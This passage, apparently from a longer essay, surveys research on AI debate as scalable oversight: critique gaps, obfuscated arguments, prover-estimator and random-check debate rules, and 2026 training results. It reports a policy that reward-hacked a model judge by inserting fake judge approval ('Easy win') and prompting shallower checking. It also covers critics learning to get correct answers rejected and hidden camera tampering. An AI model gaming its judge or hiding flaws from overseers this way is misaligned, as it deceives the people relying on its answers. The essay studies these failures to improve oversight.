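A critic can have good reason to think an answer is wrong without being able to say why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a topic, to judge whether a summary has a flaw, and to write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks together, so any flaw it could recognise when judging a summary should also have been available to it when writing a critique.

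The experiment compared the model's skill at rating summaries with its skill at criticising them. The model wrote two summaries, and one was chosen in two ways. The first method kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the summary with the less serious criticism was kept. If the model's ratings lead to better choices, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out.

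For summaries, the ratings led to better choices, and the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. There was a gap in the same direction on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about making a formula true. The critiques did better on addition and on a reading comprehension test, so the gap depends on the task.

A gap like this doesn't prove that the model knows of a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be worse. Such a hunch is right more often than not, but it doesn't identify a flaw that a debater could show a judge. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning on both the answers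 and the critiques.

#### A program that searches in the wrong place

Arcadia Alignment published an example from a programming contest. In one step of the problem, a factory has to process W items as cheaply as possible. It can buy machines of type S, which process A items each and cost P, and machines of type T, which process B items each and cost Q. If it buys t machines of type T, the total cost is

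cost(t) = P × ⌈max(0, W − tB)/A⌉ + Q × t

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The policy's program looks for the best t between 0 and ⌈W/B⌉ using ternary search. It compares the costs at two points, roughly one third and two thirds of the way along the range. If the lower point is at least as cheap, it discards everything above the upper point, and otherwise it discards everything below the lower one. It repeats this until at most three values are left, then tries them all. This is reliable if the cost is unimodal, meaning that it falls to a single minimum and then rises. Rounding up can make the cost rise and fall several times.

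The researchers sampled many critiques of the program and examined the one that most turned the judge against it. In that critique, the critic correctly said that the cost was "not guaranteed to be unimodal" and that the search could discard the true minimum. The critic then tried two inputs, admitted that the program got both right, and asserted that some larger case would fail.

The critique's arithmetic was also wrong. For W = 6, A = 2, P = 3, B = 3 and Q = 4, it gave the costs for t = 0, 1 and 2 as 9, 7 and 8, but they are 9, 10 and 8. The correct costs rise before they fall, which would have proved the critic's point about the shape of the cost. The program still gets this input right because it tries all three values of t.

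A small change gives an input that fails. Take W = 6, A = 4, P = 3, B = 2 and Q = 1:

| Machines of type T | Items left for type S | Machines of type S | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The program compares t = 1 with t = 2. Since 4 is less than 5, it discards t = 3, tries the other three values and returns 4, but the true minimum is 3. If the factory has only this one step and a budget of 3, the whole program prints that the factory can process 4 items, when the right answer is 6.

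The search fails whenever W = 3B, A is at least 2B but less than 3B, and P is more than 2Q, so this failure is not a rare coincidence. A critic could state one failing input and trace the search in about thirty words, which is within even the shortest word limit Kenton and colleagues used. The critic had found the weakness and needed only a few lines of correct arithmetic to demonstrate it. Arcadia Alignment had switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. With room to experiment, the critic might well have found a failing input. A more capable policy, though, will probably make mistakes that take more work to demonstrate.

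In another published example, the judge's estimate depended on one number. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and it used a formula guessed from a single sample. Two critics tested the formula on the same tree, a centre with two branches of length one. One calculated 6 steps, which agreed with the formula, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. The other calculated 4 steps and said the formula was wrong, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

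The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first branch, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other branch. So the successful critic found an input on which the program does fail, but gave the wrong reason, and the judge accepted it anyway.

### The judge is not moved by a good critique

A judge that accepts bad arithmetic may also ignore a sound objection. Kenton and colleagues studied this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic, using ground truth. In one run, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In another, it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict. The comparison also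 doesn't rule out that the critic had difficulty explaining what was wrong with a solution, even when it classified the solution correctly.

Elasky and colleagues found more direct evidence of how judges can fail. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the share of cases in which the judge checked the solution fell by tens of percentage points after a critic spoke. Those critics had little useful information, but a judge that stops checking could just as easily miss a correct objection.

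Critics can also damage their own credibility. Arcadia Alignment's critics had no private space to think, so they often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers note that by then the judge had good reason to be suspicious of them.

Some flaws are hard to explain briefly. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that the limits also prevent critics from explaining subtle errors in enough depth.

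A hypothetical forecast multiplies ten factors, each 10% too high, so its result is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the correct value. A critic with 150 words has fifteen for each factor, and a judge who looks at any one factor will see a reasonable estimate. The method from the 2018 proposal, in which the debaters narrow a dispute to one small point, doesn't work well here because it relies on the judge recognising an error at the end, and every small point is only slightly wrong.

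### The question does not cover the flaw

Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on whether the final answer was correct, so a solution could reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still deserve full reward. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Training on many fractions would discourage this trick, because it gives wrong answers for others, such as 1/6 for 13/36. But a bad method that worked on every training problem would survive, however good the critic and the judge were. Measuring proposer accuracy on the same kind of problem wouldn't reveal it either. Kenton and colleagues point out that RLVR has the same weakness, because it also checks only the final answer.

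The narrow question also makes the judge's work harder. A judge that finds a mistake in the reasoning can't simply reject the solution, because the final answer might still be right. It may have to solve the problem itself, which is often much harder than checking one step.

In Arcadia Alignment's programming debates, the judge had to decide whether a program would pass all the hidden tests. A program with a security hole can pass them all, so a judge that followed its instructions would ignore an objection about the hole, and the critic would gain nothing by raising it.

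An answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on twenty independent outcomes and reports only one that improved, with a result that would occur by chance 5% of the time. The probability of finding at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the debate is about whether each statement in the report is accurate, the critic has no false statement to point to. If the debate is about whether the drug works, the critic can object to the selective reporting, but only if it knows about the other nineteen outcomes.

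Saunders and colleagues give a milder example of a misleading omission. A model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. They also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they intended in each. Other people who searched for flaws found the intended one 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques from a model. Even with critiques, they missed more than half of these flaws, although the writers had been able to state each one.

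It can be hard to choose a debate question that covers everything that matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. If the debate is about whether the footage will look good, the correct answer is yes and an honest critic has nothing to expose. Asking whether the people will really be safe makes the tampering relevant, but the critic then has to discover it and convince a judge who sees only the footage.

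## How does this differ from obfuscated arguments, and do the remedies for those help?

An obfuscated argument argues for a false conclusion and contains an error that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't show the judge where the argument goes wrong. When a policy's answer has an unexposed flaw, however, the debaters may not know that anything is wrong. Theorists have designed several sets of debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments, and some of these rules could also catch unexposed flaws.

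### Debates between people about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a trial of the 2018 proposal in which people played the debaters and the judges. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers themselves.

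Barnes and Christiano changed the debate rules to stop dishonest debaters from using familiar tricks, such as dodging questions or switching between two meanings of a word. One rule, meant for AI debaters, saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy can't adjust its meaning to fit the rest of the debate because it has no record of it. But dishonest debaters could still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, and the researchers had no fix for this.

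They define the problem by these conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A few bad steps are enough to make the whole argument fail.
- The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a bad one.
- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are, so the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a dishonest critic can give the same reply to a good argument. Honest arguments in the trial were also long, and a mistake in any of many places could have ruined them. Two of them had about 30 statements each before they were even half written out. By the time the debaters reached a small point the judge could assess, they might disagree only about whether it was 96% or 100% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a point to side with the honest debater.

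An honest debater could escape the problem of obfuscated arguments by convincing the judge that an opponent would have found any mistake in her argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that she can't convince the judge of this. She may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to put into an argument.

They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors, so it is unclear how hard the errors were to find.

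### How to hide an error from yourself

To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of these statements must be false, but she doesn't know which. She then defends each statement the same way, and repeats this for each new statement.

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims

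(1) A
(2) A implies F

If A is true, (2) is false, and if A is false, (1) is false. To defend (1), she picks another such statement B and claims

(1.1) B implies A
(1.2) (B implies A) implies A

She splits (2) in the same way, using a third statement. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

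Their other example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The question is whether the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that identifies composite numbers without finding their factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

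As stated, this has a small gap. A product of two different primes always has one factor below its square root and one above, so the honest debater can always name a false claim in the first round. The dishonest debater can repair the argument by considering only numbers up to the square root, since a composite number must have a factor in that range. The debate then goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.
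2. The honest debater knows that one half does, but finding out which would be a step towards factoring the number, which is thought to be infeasible. She has to guess.
3. They split the chosen half again, and after about 1,024 splits they reach a single number, which the judge can check by division.

If the honest debater guesses at random, her chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The prime-counting debate described earlier has the same weakness, because it works only if Bob can tell which half has a false count.

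Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA argument would fool a real judge. The honest debater could explain that checking her proof is much easier than factoring, so the judge has a reason to trust it if her opponent finds no mistake. They gave the example because it is simple, and worried more about cases like the physics questions, where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power can settle problems in the class MA, where a debater can write out a whole proof and a checker can verify it quickly using random choices. The original hope was to reach PSPACE, as in the 2018 result.

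### The two problems side by side

| | Obfuscated argument | Unexposed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Where is the error?** | In the argument that supports a false conclusion | In the policy's answer, whatever argument supports it |
| **Which model does training optimise?** | The debater, to win debates | The policy, to give answers that the judge accepts |
| **Do the debaters know the conclusion is false?** | Yes, but they can't locate the bad step | Possibly not, and the critic may not even suspect it |
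| **What must a remedy do?** | Let the honest debater win without locating the bad step, and still let good long arguments win | Make the wrong answer earn less than a correct one, even if no debater suspects it |

In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so debate rules that let her express this knowledge could be enough to solve the problem. When a policy and its critic both believe a wrong answer, neither has this knowledge, and the designer of the debate has to bring in information from elsewhere, such as a human check.

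The two problems merge when the policy is also the proposer. Elasky and colleagues, for example, had the proposer generate its own answer and the critic then decide whether to agree. In the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's visible solution contained both the final answer and the argument for it, so each update changed how the policy argued as well as what it answered. If long, tangled solutions with wrong answers get past the critic more often than short ones, training will make tangled solutions more common, even if the policy never tries to hide anything.

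The two problems also overlap when the answer itself contains a long argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and the programmer who wrote it probably can't either. Everyone suspects a flaw without having found one, so this case is more like obfuscation than like a wrong date that both models believe.

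### Earlier remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. The critic then only has to point to one bad step, and the human checks only that step. However, an AI may reach an answer using shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, and an argument without those shortcuts could be far too long to write.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 blog post, described a way to test whether a debater can really answer the questions her argument relies on. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of his opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it. But for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to produce even one question with a known answer. The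 debater could also say that she doesn't know, which would count against her only if the test questions were as hard as the real ones, and nobody knew how to guarantee that they were.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic an easier job. The critic, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published the idea in 2025. Three researchers who joined them for the July 2026 revision found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

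Alice, the prover, plays the role of proposer, and Bob is the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob puts on her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims that together would settle it.
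3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. The judge's software draws a set of true and false subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she pays him.
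5. Alice picks a subclaim to split further. In the last round, the human decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and that verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes grow with each round, so a debater who was right from the beginning can recover any earlier losses.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support a drug, and Alice lists the papers that do. The invented example below has one round of splitting, with stakes of 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human's verdict.

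| The truth | What Bob does | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the drug | Tells the truth | 0.06 |
| 66 papers support the drug | Pretends that most papers don't | 0.26 |
| 50 papers support the drug | Tells the truth | 0.06 |
| 50 papers support the drug | Pretends that one of the 50 is flawed | 0.02 |
| 49 papers support the drug, but Alice lists 50 | Says that one of the 50 is flawed, without knowing which | 0 |

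Alice's argument in the last row is obfuscated. Bob gives each paper on her list a 98% chance of being sound. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.02 in 98% of cases and loses 0.98 in the other 2%, which averages to zero. So Bob wins without finding the flawed paper. Alice would have done better to give the correct answer and earn the opening reward.

When 66 papers support the drug, Bob would be penalized too heavily for denying it. He would have to claim that at least 17 of the 66 are flawed, which means giving each paper, on average, about a 26% chance of being flawed. Alice can pick one that he doubts at least that much, and the human will confirm that it is sound. When only 50 support it, Bob can overturn the majority by giving each paper a 2% chance of being flawed. His penalty is then 0.02 for lying and 0.06 for telling the truth, so he lies, and Alice gets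 little reward for a correct answer.

#### Stability and the guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For the conclusion that most of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is about 4 if 66 papers support it and 50 if only 50 do. For a proof in which every step must be right, ρ is the number of steps.

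Their main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of rounds of splitting:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, and her argument doesn't have to be stable.

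Together, these mean that Alice earns most by being right, provided she can find a stable argument. If all her arguments are unstable, she may lose even when she is right, so the theorem needs stability for the debate to be useful. The debate is safe even without stability, because Alice can't use the instability to gain by being wrong.

The proof of soundness starts with a Bob who gives every possibility the same probability. Whenever Alice has a way to tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them until that way stops working. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so Bob ends up with estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average.

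This procedure can't be run in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The drug example illustrates stability, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical estimator for it.

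### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The challenge in 2020 was to tell good long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many good ones too. Barnes doubted that the new rules solved the examples in the 2020 post and called the paper's title a bit misleading. The July 2026 revision keeps that title, but its abstract says only that the rules mitigate the problem.

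Mathematical proofs show what remains unsolved. Suppose Alice repeatedly halves a 1,024-step proof, reaching single steps after ten rounds. Both halves of each split must be right, so ρ is 2 and ρ¹⁰ is 1,024. The incentive to be honest is then about as weak as if the judge had checked one step at random, and the debaters' understanding of the proof adds nothing.

Irving replied that he agreed with Barnes and that experiments since the 2020 post had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He hoped to see more debates between people, as well as datasets built to test for obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, was more optimistic. He suggested that the new result should be significant for people who had thought obfuscated arguments threatened soundness as well as completeness.

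How much the limitation matters depends on how often debaters can find stable arguments for what they know. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a human judge may be unable to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes mentions translation as a likely exception, because a model might learn to translate a language from untranslated text alone and know that a translation is right without having a compact argument for it.

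Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgements. They suggest using proof-checking software for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. That seems sensible, but neither method would suit many answers, such as legal analyses in which every step matters and none is formal. Barnes's objection implies that a policy trained this way would receive low rewards for some correct answers because their support is fragile. If the estimator is worse than the one in the theorem, the policy could then replace those answers with wrong ones whose support looks more robust.

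### Checking a subclaim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proposed simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. A human judges the last subclaim.

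If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting the drug and most papers in fact don't, at least 17 on her list must be wrong. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them. If she lists only 50, he can show that one error would overturn her conclusion, and she loses.

Alice's chance of being caught in a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 with ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds. At that rate, a developer would need to run the debate 191 times for a 95% chance of catching a lie, compared with 970,299 checks to examine every subclaim if each split has 99.

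Bob only has to understand how the subclaims fit together. He doesn't have to know which are false, or even suspect that any are. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect their rules to make training more stable for this reason, but they ran no experiments.

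They also prove that no rules can do substantially better on these problems if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Any such method needs at least on the order of ρᵈ verdicts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, so a single AI has to prove its answers to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, this works if a small share of wrong human verdicts can't change the result, or if the verdicts have a certain algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of Li and colleagues' own, and human judgement seems unlikely to have the structure the second requires.

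### Would these rules catch flaws in a policy's answers?

Suppose a policy gives the wrong date for a treaty, and Bob, an estimator with the same weights, has learned the same wrong date. He might assign a 95% probability to the policy's answer. Under the prover-estimator rules, if Alice, the prover, then says that each of his estimates is about right, neither gains nor loses reward after the opening. She keeps 95% of the maximum opening reward, the same as she would for a correct date if Bob were equally confident in it.

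The soundness theorem can hold even if Bob can't tell which of Alice's answers are wrong. Suppose Alice gets one date in five wrong, and Bob gives every date an 80% chance of being right. Her average reward would stay within the theorem's limit, but right and wrong dates would earn the same reward, so training wouldn't favor the right ones.

Bob does have an incentive to explore, because he loses the opening reward if he agrees with Alice. He might happen to put a low probability on the date. If Alice objected, the debate could end with a human looking up the date, and Bob would win. After enough such debates, he might learn which of her answers are wrong, even if he had no doubts about them at the start. This would depend on Alice challenging him, and on there being enough exploration in training to find the error.

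The random checks proposed by Li and colleagues seem better suited to unexposed flaws. If the treaty date is one of Alice's subclaims, Bob may pick it by chance, and the human can then look it up even though neither debater suspected it. When their conditions hold, a truthful Alice with a stable argument always wins, while a wrong answer sometimes loses. In the selection formula, the policy moves towards hidden errors when they earn more than correct answers, which cannot happen under these conditions.

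The advantage for correct answers may be small, though. If a single debate exposes a lie only 1 time in 64, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by only about 1.2. If the developer runs 191 debates for each answer and rewards only answers that survive all of them, training multiplies the ratio by more than 13,000. The developer can therefore strengthen the selection by running more debates and collecting more human verdicts.

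Both sets of rules still miss an error that the human accepts when judging the final subclaims. In the theory, the human's verdicts on those subclaims count as the truth, and an answer is correct if it follows from them. The hypothetical forecast described earlier, in which each of ten factors is 10% too high, would pass if the human found each factor reasonable, and checking more factors at random wouldn't help.

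Irving acknowledged this problem when a commenter asked about judges with a consistent bias. He described debate as a faster way to get the result of a huge number of human judgements, so if those judgements are biased, the result may be unsafe before the debaters do anything. He was particularly concerned about using AI for safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If a model replaces the human as final judge, it may share the policy's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, and that a human overseeing a much more capable AI might fail in different ways.

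An incomplete list of subclaims can also hide a flaw. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees in advance on how subclaims combine, and that a human can easily check that a proposed split is valid. These assumptions are reasonable for a vote among a known set of papers, but harder to satisfy for a research report, where Alice might leave out the studies that found no effect. Every subclaim Bob picked would then be true. Splitting a question also can't reveal a flaw that the question doesn't cover, such as the security hole described earlier.

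The prover-estimator theorem mostly doesn't cover flaws that only the author knows about, such as those in the informed oversight examples. Irving says that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, which might be possible if the two are similar models and Bob can see her thoughts or context. Kenton and colleagues hid the proposer's private reasoning from the critic, so their setup didn't meet this condition.

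The random checks don't require Bob to share Alice's knowledge, but they may reject good and bad answers alike. In one of those examples, a string is good if no short input to a one-way function produces it. An honest author who argued by ruling out every short input would need about 10²⁴ subclaims, all of which would have to be true. Bob would show that the argument was too sensitive, and the author would lose. A dishonest author who had secretly planted an input would lose too. The rules would prevent the dishonest author from being rewarded, but they couldn't teach a policy to do the task.

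### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had suggested in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a safety argument could rely on this kind of training. Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

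They trained the estimator in every iteration to match those judgements, but its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although its input included the passage.

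Guan and Hou summarise this as agents converging to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. Their data fit the "no information" description better. If the prover had learned to exploit the estimator, its behaviour should have changed and its reward should have risen, but neither happened. They updated the 1-billion-parameter prover only once every five iterations, for up to 100 iterations, so it received at most 20 updates. It may have had too little training to reach any equilibrium.

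Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because good incentives in theory don't guarantee that a model can learn to follow them. Their experiment can't show whether structure or scale was responsible, since the models were small, the judgements were noisy and the debates were short. It also departed from the rules in one important way, by training the estimator to be accurate instead of to win. Guan and Hou accept that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate, which they never tested on obfuscated arguments. They recommend first training an estimator on a clean set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then testing it on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

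## What happened when policies were trained on debate verdicts?

In the summer of 2026, two teams published results from training policies on debate verdicts. In both cases the policy's answers became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. Both teams also saw critics learn to get correct answers rejected. There is less evidence about how often wrong answers survived the debate, because the teams' main measures combine wrong answers that were accepted with correct answers that were rejected.

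In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. But they told each debater which side to argue, so no policy was learning to choose better answers.

### Training against a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and kept half for validation. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon passed it.

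When the policy trained against the judge without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to approve its own work in comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also made very confident assertions, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed, although its instructions said every problem could be solved.

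One of the published solutions is about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on the pile in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

The policy's solution counted 2⁷ = 128 orders, on the basis that any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile and that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, giving k + 2 possibilities. Summing these over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704 orders.

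After reaching 128, the policy filled the rest of its solution with made-up approval. It wrote that the opponent could find no flaws, although this run had no opponent, and added "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge accepted the answer. In its summary of the argument, the judge put letter 9 last instead of first and didn't notice the discrepancy.

A critic could easily demonstrate this error. If only letter 7 is left, the possible orders are 9 then 7, 7 then 9, and 7 alone, but the policy counts only one of them. Nobody had a reason to point this out, so the wrong answer earned a vote just as a correct one would have.

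The judge also checked less as training went on. Its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the policy's writing must have caused the shift. A policy can therefore get errors past a judge by making errors that the judge can't recognise or by writing in a style that leads the judge to check less.

Tricks of the second kind seem to spread easily. Under RLVR, the policy did much better on training problems than on validation problems, but the gap was smaller when a model judged the answers. Training on a fifth of the data widened the gap much more for RLVR than for the lone judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a policy could learn a trick on a few problems and use it everywhere, while a mistake about piles of letters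 should spread more slowly because it helps only on similar problems.

### Training with a critic

With a critic in the game, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak, and then it held.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to the peak |
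| Reference answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and RLVR (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. This seems right, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is of limited use.

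The difference in peak accuracy is based on three runs without a critic and four with one. The debate runs had different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge the estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The stability is also hard to interpret because, after the same number of steps, the debate policy had probably undergone less optimisation than the one without a critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy's solutions. According to the selection formula, less optimisation would by itself delay the point at which hidden errors start to replace correct answers.

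Two results suggest that slower training isn't the whole explanation. First, debate reached a higher peak, whereas slower training along the same path should reach the same peak later. Second, the policy's accuracy didn't collapse even after the policy had apparently stopped making progress. Kenton and colleagues tested each version of the policy against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The policy's win rate improved until about 40% of the way through training, when its accuracy also levelled off, and the critic seemed to stop improving at about 25%. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

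#### A subtle error that the critic exposed

In one published debate, the method worked as intended. The problem was to find the smallest possible value of E × (8 − E), where E is the sum of three positive numbers. The product of the numbers is 1, and E plus the sum of their reciprocals is 8. The policy showed that E must be at least about 3.62, assumed that E could equal this bound, and got an answer of about 15.86.

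But no three positive numbers satisfy the conditions when E equals the bound. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so a rough numerical check might not have revealed the mistake. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that at this value of E the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, when it needs three. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the answer. The judge could not solve the problem itself, so this is the kind of case in which a critic should help most.

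In another debate from about the same stage of training, the policy correctly solved a logarithm problem, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge went through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often critics succeeded.

#### Other methods that did not work

Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler ways of helping the judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the one it considered better. The policy exploited this judge faster than it had exploited the original judge, because the new judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps, which should make errors easier to spot. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from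 the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also ran preliminary debates against critics with fixed weights, and debates in which the judge could declare a draw. These did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. That is a strong conclusion to draw from preliminary runs, and Arcadia Alignment found in best-of-n tests that optimising the critic added almost nothing.

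### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

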